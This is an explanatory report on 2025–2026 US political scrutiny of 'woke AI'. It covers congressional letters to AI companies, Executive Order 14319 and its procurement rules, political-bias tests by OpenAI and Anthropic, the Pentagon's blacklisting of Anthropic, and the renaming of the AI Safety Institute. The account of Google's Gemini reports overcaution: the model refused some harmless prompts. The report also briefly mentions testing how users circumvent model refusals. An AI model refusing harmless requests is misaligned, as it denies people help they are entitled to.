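# "Woke AI" scrutiny in 2025 and how AI safety researchers describe their work in Washington

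## The House Judiciary Committee's March 2025 letters to AI companies

Critics use the label "woke AI" for AI models that they say favour progressive views over accuracy. In 2025 this complaint became a matter of US federal policy. The Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee asked sixteen AI companies for records of their dealings with the Biden administration, President Trump signed an executive order on the political leanings of language models, and the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute. Researchers who study the dangers of AI found the terms they used in documents about censorship, and had to decide how to describe their work to officials who distrusted it.

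The dispute conflates several kinds of work. AI safety is research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, failure or loss of human control. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Bias research is the study of whether a system treats groups of people unfairly. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Trust and safety is company work on what users may post or what a product may output, including content moderation.

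These fields have different aims but share methods. A developer can train a model on human ratings of its answers, give it written instructions that the user never sees, or filter its output. Developers use the same methods to stop a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen, to keep it from insulting a religious group, and to determine how it talks about abortion. Someone who objects to a model's answers on abortion therefore has some reason to examine these methods, even though a researcher who uses them to block instructions for growing pathogens may have no view on abortion.

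Bias work became a national political issue in February 2024, when Google's Gemini model produced images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms for users who had asked for German soldiers from 1943. Requests for popes, Vikings and the American founders produced similar errors. Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that staff had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. By this account, Google had over-corrected for a known weakness of image models. Critics thought employees had put ideology ahead of fact, and Trump's executive order of July 2025 cited the episode as an example.

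### The staff report of December 2024

Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, had chaired the Judiciary Committee since January 2023 and had spent much of that time pursuing a related charge that federal officials pressured social media companies to remove lawful posts. AI entered the inquiry through research grants. In February 2024 the committee's subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a report on the National Science Foundation, which had funded university and non-profit teams to build automated tools against online misinformation. Hageman, a member of the subcommittee, wrote in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* that taxpayers were paying for tools to censor speech "at scale" and that the foundation had tried to hide its role.

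A second report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, followed on December 18, 2024, a month before Biden left office. The House Judiciary Committee's *Reports* page lists it by its subtitle, "The Federal Government's Attempt to Control Artificial Intelligence to Suppress Free Speech".

The argument begins with the "voluntary commitments" that the Biden White House collected from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release with help from outside experts, and to research ways to avoid harmful bias and discrimination. Committee staff held that these promises were voluntary in name only. When the White House collected the first of them, it was also drafting an executive order on AI and calling for legislation, so companies had reason to worry about the consequences of refusing.

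After discussing coercion, the staff turned to the term "harmful bias", which the Biden administration used for model behaviour that treats groups of people unfairly. They argued that the term has no fixed boundary, so an official who dislikes an opinion can call it harmful bias, or misinformation, and ask a company to train it out of the model. Finally, they argued that if a federal body examines models before their public release, officials become gatekeepers and companies will shape their products to win approval.

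The staff also quoted Greg Lukianoff, president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. He had warned the subcommittee that a regulatory panic could leave a small number of people to decide, in the name of "safety" or "alignment", which ideas and even which questions to permit. Lukianoff was describing alignment, until then a technical term that few people in Congress had reason to use, as a possible pretext for limiting speech.

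Under the recommendations, Congress would keep the federal government out of private decisions about algorithms and training data where these concern "misinformation" or "bias". It would also end federal funding for research related to censorship, and end work with foreign bodies on AI rules that lead to censorship. Finally, it would avoid needless regulation, on the grounds that regulation gives officials leverage.

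The point about vocabulary is probably the strongest of the three. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, published guidance on generative AI that listed harmful bias and misinformation as risks alongside help in making chemical and biological weapons. A reader worried about free speech could reasonably ask what else might count as a risk. The gatekeeping point is weaker. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), housed at NIST, could not block a model's release and tested models only with the developer's agreement. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, but not to wait for approval.

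### What Jordan asked for

Jordan sent the letters on March 13, 2025, a month after a committee hearing titled *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2025). The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the recipients: Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. These are the same sixteen companies that had signed the voluntary commitments, which explains why Adobe and Salesforce got letters, though few people associate them with political chatbots, and why Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed, did not.

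Jordan asked each company for its communications from January 2020 to January 20, 2025, the day Biden left office, about moderating or suppressing the content, inputs or outputs of AI systems. That period included the last year of Trump's first term, though Jordan wrote only of pressure from the Biden administration. It excluded anything officials might ask of the companies after Trump's return. The deadline was March 27, two weeks away. Jordan also gave the companies notice to preserve relevant records in the meantime, including those they would normally delete.

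The phrase "any third parties" matters most to people outside the companies, because it extended Jordan's request beyond messages between a company and the government. A company could send Congress emails from a university laboratory that had tested a model for unfair treatment of job applicants, or from a non-profit that had advised the company on which dangerous requests a model should refuse. The laboratory or non-profit would have no say and might not even learn of it.

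Jordan's account of the alleged pressure also extended well beyond bias. The letter presents several things as evidence of one campaign: the companies' pledges to reduce harmful bias and algorithmic discrimination, the creation of AISI, pre-deployment testing (checking a model for dangerous abilities or flaws before its public release), and the August 2024 agreements giving AISI access to major new OpenAI and Anthropic models before and after release. This groups tests of whether a model can help an amateur make a weapon with promises about fairness.

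Some press reports wrongly called the letters subpoenas. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* did so in both its headline and its text. The letters were document requests, which ask for cooperation, whereas a subpoena compels an answer and a recipient who defies it risks a vote of contempt. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, its running list of correspondence, lists all sixteen items of March 13 as plain letters and a March 6 item to Alphabet, about its dealings with the Biden administration, as a subpoena. Two weeks before the AI letters, the committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) had announced subpoenas to eight companies. Five of them were also among the sixteen that received the AI letters, which makes the confusion understandable.

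The committee's requests can still turn into subpoenas, so a company that receives one has reason to treat it as a possible first step. On December 15, 2025, Jordan and two colleagues wrote to eight health insurers about fraud, and all eight received subpoenas on February 9, 2026.

### The arguments over the inquiry

The letters raise a legitimate constitutional concern. American officials may try to persuade a private company to suppress speech, but they may not threaten it into doing so. A unanimous Supreme Court restated that rule in May 2024, in the National Rifle Association's case against a New York insurance regulator. Such pressure is also hard to detect from outside, because companies that give in seldom want to publicise it.

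There was some evidence that the government had put such pressure on social media companies. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the law professor Jonathan Turley cited the "Twitter files", internal records that Musk opened to journalists after buying the company (Turley (2025)). Turley said the emails showed officials singling out individuals and groups for censorship, after years in which members of Congress had denied any coordination. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Jordan in August 2024 that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company over COVID-19 posts, including humour and satire. The courts never settled whether this amounted to coercion. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the main lawsuit because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries. On this view, the committee was doing what the courts had failed to do, and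 it could hardly prove its case before seeing the documents.

Craig Aaron of Free Press, a media-policy group, defined censorship more narrowly at the February hearing, as government action to chill or punish speech (Aaron, 2025). He said a private company that chooses not to amplify a view is not censoring anyone. Jordan could accept that definition. Under it, Google's decision to tune Gemini as it did was not censorship, however poor the result, but a federal demand for the same tuning would be. The two sides would then disagree about whether any official caused an AI model to withhold or change lawful output.

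In the letter, Jordan treated safety testing as a form of speech control without citing a single lawful answer that testing had altered. AISI's published test results don't suggest one. Its reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 covered biology, hacking and software engineering. The o1 report came out on the same day as the committee's staff report. The Sonnet test also examined how easily a user could get around the model's refusals. Refusals limit output, so the committee's worry has some basis even here. But refusing to help with a pathogen is very different from suppressing a political opinion, and Jordan did not connect the two in the letter.

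Critics also applied the principle to the committee, which is itself part of the government. In a September 2025 letter, Google told Jordan that Biden officials had pressed it over YouTube videos that broke none of its rules, and that such pressure was wrong. It also offered creators it had removed for political speech a way to return. The House Judiciary Committee's *Press Releases* page credits Jordan's oversight for the offer. Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025) replied that Jordan was boasting of what Google's letter condemned, and suggested that Google's lawyers had given him a victory that meant much less than it seemed to. The objection suggests that a company could have concluded from the March letters that it should both resist officials who want content changed and keep this committee happy, though it does not show that the Biden administration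 behaved well.

### What came of the letters

It is not publicly known what the sixteen companies handed over. The committee's list of letters shows no follow-up to the AI request through July 22, 2026, and its list of reports shows none on the subject through July 1, 2026. Neither list points to a hearing or a bill based on the companies' answers. These absences are weak evidence, since companies may have complied quietly and the list of letters is incomplete. It omits a subpoena that Jordan sent to OpenAI in November 2025.

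That subpoena shows that the committee's attention had turned to foreign rules on speech. According to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025), Jordan wanted to know how the company had dealt with foreign governments whose rules might limit what Americans can say, and named the European Union, the United Kingdom and Brazil. MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) attributed the subpoena to ChatGPT's status as a "very large online platform" under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how big internet services handle illegal and harmful content. The committee had already held a hearing on European regulation, which Tech Policy Press' *US House Judiciary Hearing on Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation* described as part of a wider conservative campaign to discredit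 foreign technology rules.

The foreign inquiry led to a staff report on the European Commission in February 2026, based on subpoenaed company documents. The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) refers to more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 and says that the Commission got large social media platforms to change their global moderation rules. In March 2026 Jordan reminded ten companies, now including xAI as well as OpenAI, that their subpoenas remained in force. By then, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), the companies had produced thousands of documents about their contacts with European officials. None of this concerned AISI or the testing of models. In its listed letters and reports up to July 2026,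 the committee neither documented nor withdrew the charge from its March 2025 letters that American safety testing was a channel for censorship.

### Two precedents for outside researchers

An inquiry can harm researchers even if it ends without a finding, and the committee's earlier work on social media is the best-known example. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied the abuse of online platforms, including child exploitation and false claims about vaccines. It and the University of Washington ran the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked misleading claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections. Jordan's committee came to see the partnership as a way for the government to censor by proxy, and in November 2023 it published a report accusing federal agencies of working with universities to do this. The researchers denied the accusation.

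By June 2024 the observatory had lost most of its staff. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, had left the previous November, and Stanford did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, which broke the news, reported that conservative groups had sued the observatory and its researchers three times and that Stanford had spent millions of dollars on their defence. It also reported that the committee had named undergraduate and graduate students in its subpoena requests and published the names. The Washington Post, quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024), attributed the legal costs to two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries combined. It is unclear how much of those costs the committee caused.

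The observatory also had trouble raising funds, and researchers told NPR that answering inquiries and lawsuits had taken them away from their work, according to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024). The election partnership announced that it would not work on the 2024 election or later ones. Jordan wrote, "Free speech wins again!" Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory, and the work on child safety continued under new leadership. Alex Abdo of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute had warned earlier, in Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack*, that the breadth of the House investigation was deterring constitutionally protected research. The outcome at Stanford fits that warning fairly well, since the group gave up elections, its most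 politically exposed subject, and kept child safety, which hardly anyone opposes.

The observatory worked on social media, but an AI governance group also became a target in November 2024. Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and its chairman from January 2025, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) describes the letter as a request that the Justice Department investigate whether foreign organisations had failed to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal to disclose it. The letter itself, also published by the committee (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024),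 differs slightly from that description, in that Cruz asserts that GovAI should register, refers to "my investigation", and asks the department for its records on the group by December 12.

Much of the conduct Cruz cites is ordinary policy research. GovAI had commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum, met policymakers in Washington and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco with the UK's AI Safety Institute. NIST had cited it several times in draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. Cruz added that the group's leaders lived in Britain and that its American branch had only a "virtual office". In a footnote, Cruz argued that the law's exemption for academic work covers only those who do nothing else, so an organisation that also advocates policies loses it. If that reading is right, a foreign research institute that publishes findings would lose the exemption if it also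 recommended a rule to Congress.

Cruz also defined AI safety in the letter, writing that "technocrats and academics" believe AI poses risks to "safety", by which they mean disinformation, bias and underrepresentation, and harm to the environment. His source, the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers all three topics. It also covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, which Cruz left out and which are much closer to the subject of the San Francisco conference. GovAI told Reuters that it was strictly independent and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence*, Reuters report carried by Business Day, 2024).

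## The July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" and federal contracts

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which sets conditions on the AI models that federal agencies may buy. Unlike Jordan's March letters, which concerned what officials had said to companies in the past, the order concerns what companies must promise if they want federal contracts. It covers large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a user's request, and does not regulate sales to private customers.

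### The terms of the order

Trump's main target was diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which he called one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), printed in the Federal Register, defines DEI broadly to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating "racial or sexual representation in model outputs", discriminating by race or sex, and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

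Trump gave three examples without naming the models. The first was recognisably Gemini's altered images of popes and other historical figures. A second model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The altered images are factual errors, the refusal is unequal treatment, and the answer about misgendering is a moral judgement that few people of any party would defend. Two of the examples involve images, although the order's requirements apply only to models that generate language.

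Agencies may buy only LLMs developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in the model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

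Under that exception, a model may write a speech in favour of gun control if a user asks for one, because the user has prompted the partisan judgment. A judgment is presumably "readily accessible" if the developer has published the instructions behind it. Trump also directed that vendors be allowed to meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it), specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

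It is unclear how far disclosure can excuse a slant. A vendor that published a partisan system prompt would seem to satisfy the disclosure exception, but its product would still have to be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. Disclosure is also no defence against a charge of untruthfulness. The ban on encoding judgments covers only what developers do intentionally, so a slant that a model learns from its training data may fall outside it.

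Trump told the budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or the command of troops. For other systems, if a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service. The order sets no cap or formula for this cost, which makes the financial risk hard to estimate. Only the government can enforce the terms, since the order gives outsiders no right to sue.

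### The budget office's memorandum

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies their instructions on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Russell Vought issued the document, memorandum M-26-04, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending. The memo turns the two principles largely into a request for paperwork.

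Every agency that seeks to buy an LLM must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox will do

Large developers already publish most of this, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work. An agency may ask for more if its planned use seems to warrant it, for instance if the public will talk to the model. The enhanced list includes system prompts, the types of output that safety filters block, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also includes the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, and Vought gives the example of "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented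 topics". Agencies can also ask what a vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. Those rules would include European law, which Jordan's committee was investigating, and the laws of California or Colorado.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the terms, and agencies should, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before extending them. Vought also told agencies to label the requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. This makes it easier to end a contract for default and may allow a fraud claim against a vendor that knowingly misstates its compliance. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. It does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

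Vought restated the neutrality principle almost word for word but dropped "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas", and he gave no reason. The order still contains those words, but an official who copies contract language from the memorandum will produce a clause that names no ideology and applies as readily to a conservative slant as to a progressive one.

It matters more to safety researchers that the memorandum does not govern agencies' development of general-purpose methods and standards for testing AI. A footnote gives "red-teaming AI capabilities" as an example. The purchasing rules therefore do not apply when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's renamed AI safety institute, develops a test for dangerous abilities.

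### Three projects under the rules

The order treats three practices very differently: training a model to admit uncertainty, teaching it to refuse help with biological weapons, and adjusting its outputs so that people of different groups appear in balanced proportions.

The truth-seeking principle requires models to admit uncertainty. An agency using the enhanced list can also ask how a model scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones, so the laboratory would be producing evidence that agencies want. It could still get into trouble by training the model to hedge on settled facts.

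Neither the order nor the memorandum mentions biological weapons. A model that refuses to give the steps for growing a pathogen has not stated anything false, and the view that strangers should not get such help is hardly partisan. One could still argue that the model must answer truthfully because the request seeks factual information. The vendor would probably have to disclose the restriction in its use policy and, if asked, in its description of its safety filters. The order does not protect such refusals, so a contract could still restrict them.

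The demographic work is the most exposed, because Trump's definition of DEI includes the manipulation of racial or sexual representation. If a user asks for stories about a mixed group of nurses, the user has prompted the choice. If the developer secretly adds the same instruction, that is close to what the order forbids, and applying it to a question about historical popes would also violate the truth-seeking requirement. A published instruction falls in the uncertain area described above. The order does not cover image generators, though Vought told agencies to apply his guidance to them where practicable. Measuring unfair treatment is safer than adjusting for it, because a test of whether a model rates identical job applications differently by race looks for discrimination, which the order also condemns.

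### Objections to the order

The most obvious objection is that nobody has defined "ideological dogma". Jordan's staff had made the same complaint about "harmful bias". Trump told OMB to avoid being too prescriptive and to give vendors latitude, which reduces the risk of micromanagement but makes it harder for vendors to know when they have broken the rules.

The rules also let vendors design and run their own bias tests and choose which ones to report to agencies. A government test would be harder for vendors to manipulate, but it would also have officials decide which political answers are correct, and the order's critics would presumably object to that more.

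The most serious objection is that the government is using its money to influence speech. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged AI companies in July 2025 to resist the order on these grounds. The administration's answer is in the order, where Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace but, as a buyer, is obliged not to procure models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

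This answer is convincing for the product an agency uses, since no agency has to buy a chatbot that misrepresents popes. It is less convincing when a company sells the same model to everyone, because a vendor that fears losing a contract may change the public version too. The principles also apply to how an LLM is "developed", which happens before the government is involved. Companies can maintain separate versions, as Anthropic does with its Claude Gov models for national security customers, but smaller vendors may find that too expensive.

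The order also raises the question of whether the administration would apply the standard evenly. In August 2025 Public Citizen, a consumer group, and its allies asked OMB to keep xAI's Grok out of government, arguing that its record of antisemitic and false outputs violated the order. The next month, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, announced a deal to offer them Grok. The announcement came before Vought's memorandum took effect, so it shows little about how agencies apply the contract terms.

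### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured political bias

Two developers published their own tests before the memorandum. In October 2025 OpenAI described a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. An AI grader scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Bias appeared mainly in answers to emotionally charged questions, and strongly charged liberal wording affected the models more than conservative wording did.

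OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so the share among political answers could be much higher.

In November 2025, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, framing the same task from opposing political positions in each pair, and had a model judge whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. The judge rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic released the test so that others could run it. In December, Vought used the term "prompt pairs" for the same kind of method.

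Both companies chose their own questions and used their own models as the main graders, though Anthropic repeated its grading with GPT-5. A model can also score well on even-handedness but fail the order's other principle, truth-seeking, if one of two paired requests rests on a false claim and the model defends both with equal skill.

### The contract clause of 2026

GSA spent much of 2026 writing a standard AI clause for federal contracts. Its first draft, in March, went well beyond Vought's paperwork requirements. It would have let the government use a model for any lawful purpose and barred the model from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A company that blocked certain biology questions without being legally required to could have breached its contract.

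Contractors objected, and GSA revised the text. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors thought the new version was better but still needed work, and that they had until August 3 to comment. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major concerns about the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. These companies want federal business, so their complaints are harder to attribute to hostility toward the administration.

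GSA issued the clause at the start of October as a "deviation", an authorised departure from the usual acquisition rules that let it act before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19 and includes some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

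The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had acted earlier. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department not to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. In the same passage, he called for models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Executive Order 14319 contains no demand like the second. Hegseth had grouped a vendor's safety limits with political slant, and Anthropic faced the consequences within weeks.

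### The ban on Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

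On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump wrote that the country would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The government relied on supply chain laws for this, rather than on the Unbiased AI Principles. Neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned race, sex or party politics.

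The government's case begins with who should decide how the military fights. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. On this view, the dispute was over whether a private company could impose limits beyond those in law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had sought an "approval role" in operations, could alter its model, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor that can withhold critical technology or put conditions on it creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

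Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. Lin relied partly on officials' words about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and partly on timing, since the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. She found no evidence that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

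Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority. Anthropic lost outright on its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. Lin held that the company's brief references to contracting statutes and to Congress's power over spending did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Another claim failed against five agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, because Anthropic had not shown that they took final action.

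The ruling leaves the government free to choose another supplier. In that respect, it is compatible with the administration's defence of Executive Order 14319, which is that a buyer may set terms. Lin objected that the punishment went beyond a refusal to buy and that speech was the reason for it.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that observers expected the government to appeal. The government had already appealed Lin's March 26 preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for a parallel case in Washington, D.C. That case concerned a second designation that Hegseth had made under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

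On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, upholding the designation by two votes to one and rejecting the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

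On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

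## How the government's AI safety institute lost the word "safety"

The Commerce Department has renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI) twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST, the institute's parent agency, also rewrote the terms on which outside researchers work with it. Some of these changes affected only vocabulary, but others ended lines of research.

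Signs of the shift appeared before any renaming. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left AISI in place. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the American delegation included nobody from AISI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that month that he would reintroduce a House bill to call AISI the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to Axios. Britain changed its institute's name first, turning its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute days after the summit and saying the body would no longer work on bias or AI-driven disinformation, Fortune (2025) reported.

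### The revised partner agreement

AISI's outside partners belonged to a consortium of more than 280 organisations, each of which signed a research agreement with NIST. When NIST first called for members in 2023, it invited "all organizations interested in AI safety".

In early March 2025, NIST sent the partners a revised agreement. WIRED obtained the details, and EMEA Tribune carried its report as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on authenticating content, tracing its origin and labelling AI-generated material, and it wanted one working group to develop tests that would "expand America's global AI position".

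The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs, according to Smith (2025), who called the change short-sighted. The administration uses "ideological bias" to mean political or social views built into a model, which is a different problem. A model that expresses no partisan opinions can still rate otherwise identical loan applications differently based on the applicant's race.

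The partners disagreed about how much the new text mattered. One researcher, who asked WIRED not to use their name for fear of reprisal, expected AI to become "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe". Another asked what it even means for humans to flourish. The phrase comes from the 2024 Republican platform, which promised AI development rooted in "free speech and human flourishing", as The National noted. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, thought the changes came more or less straight from the White House and that NIST had to rewrite the plan for the work "to continue to exist". WIRED was unsure that the wording would change what most of the researchers did.

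### A request for AISI's emails

On March 7, 2025, six days before Jordan wrote to the AI companies, the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) requested AISI's correspondence with its partners under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The group cited the House committee's December 2024 staff report as a reason the matter was of public interest. According to its announcement, *ADF asks Commerce Dept if Biden admin pressured AI developers* (2025), it wanted to learn whether the Biden administration had pressed AI developers to favour some ideas over others.

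The lawyers asked for every message between AISI staff and consortium members, and every other document AISI held, from January 1, 2023 to January 20, 2025 that contained any of these terms:

- "misinformation", "disinformation" or "malinformation"
- "harmful bias"
- any word beginning with "homogeniz"
- "bias" in the same paragraph as "AI", "GAI", "artificial intelligence", "model" or "systems"

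The first three items follow NIST's own vocabulary fairly closely, since its July 2024 guidance on generative AI listed "harmful bias or homogenization" as a risk. The last is far broader, because statisticians use "bias" for any systematic error in a measurement. If an AISI engineer wrote to a university partner, "We drew too many easy questions, which will bias our estimate of the model's score," the message would match despite having nothing to do with politics. So would a routine description of a neural network, because engineers call some of the numbers inside a model "bias" terms. Even the third item could match a biology test that mentions homogenizing a tissue sample.

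A broad search isn't improper, since someone looking for hidden pressure has reason not to guess which words officials used. But a large number of matching documents would be little evidence of censorship until somebody read them, and there is no public sign that NIST released any. Still, a partner who had emailed AISI about sampling error in 2024 could find that email covered by a request about the suppression of conservative views.

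### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on June 3, 2025. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He then promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure to "our national security standards". He did not give an example of censorship by AISI.

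Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI kept much of AISI's core work. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers, write guidance on securing AI systems and run unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", all of which AISI had already been responsible for.

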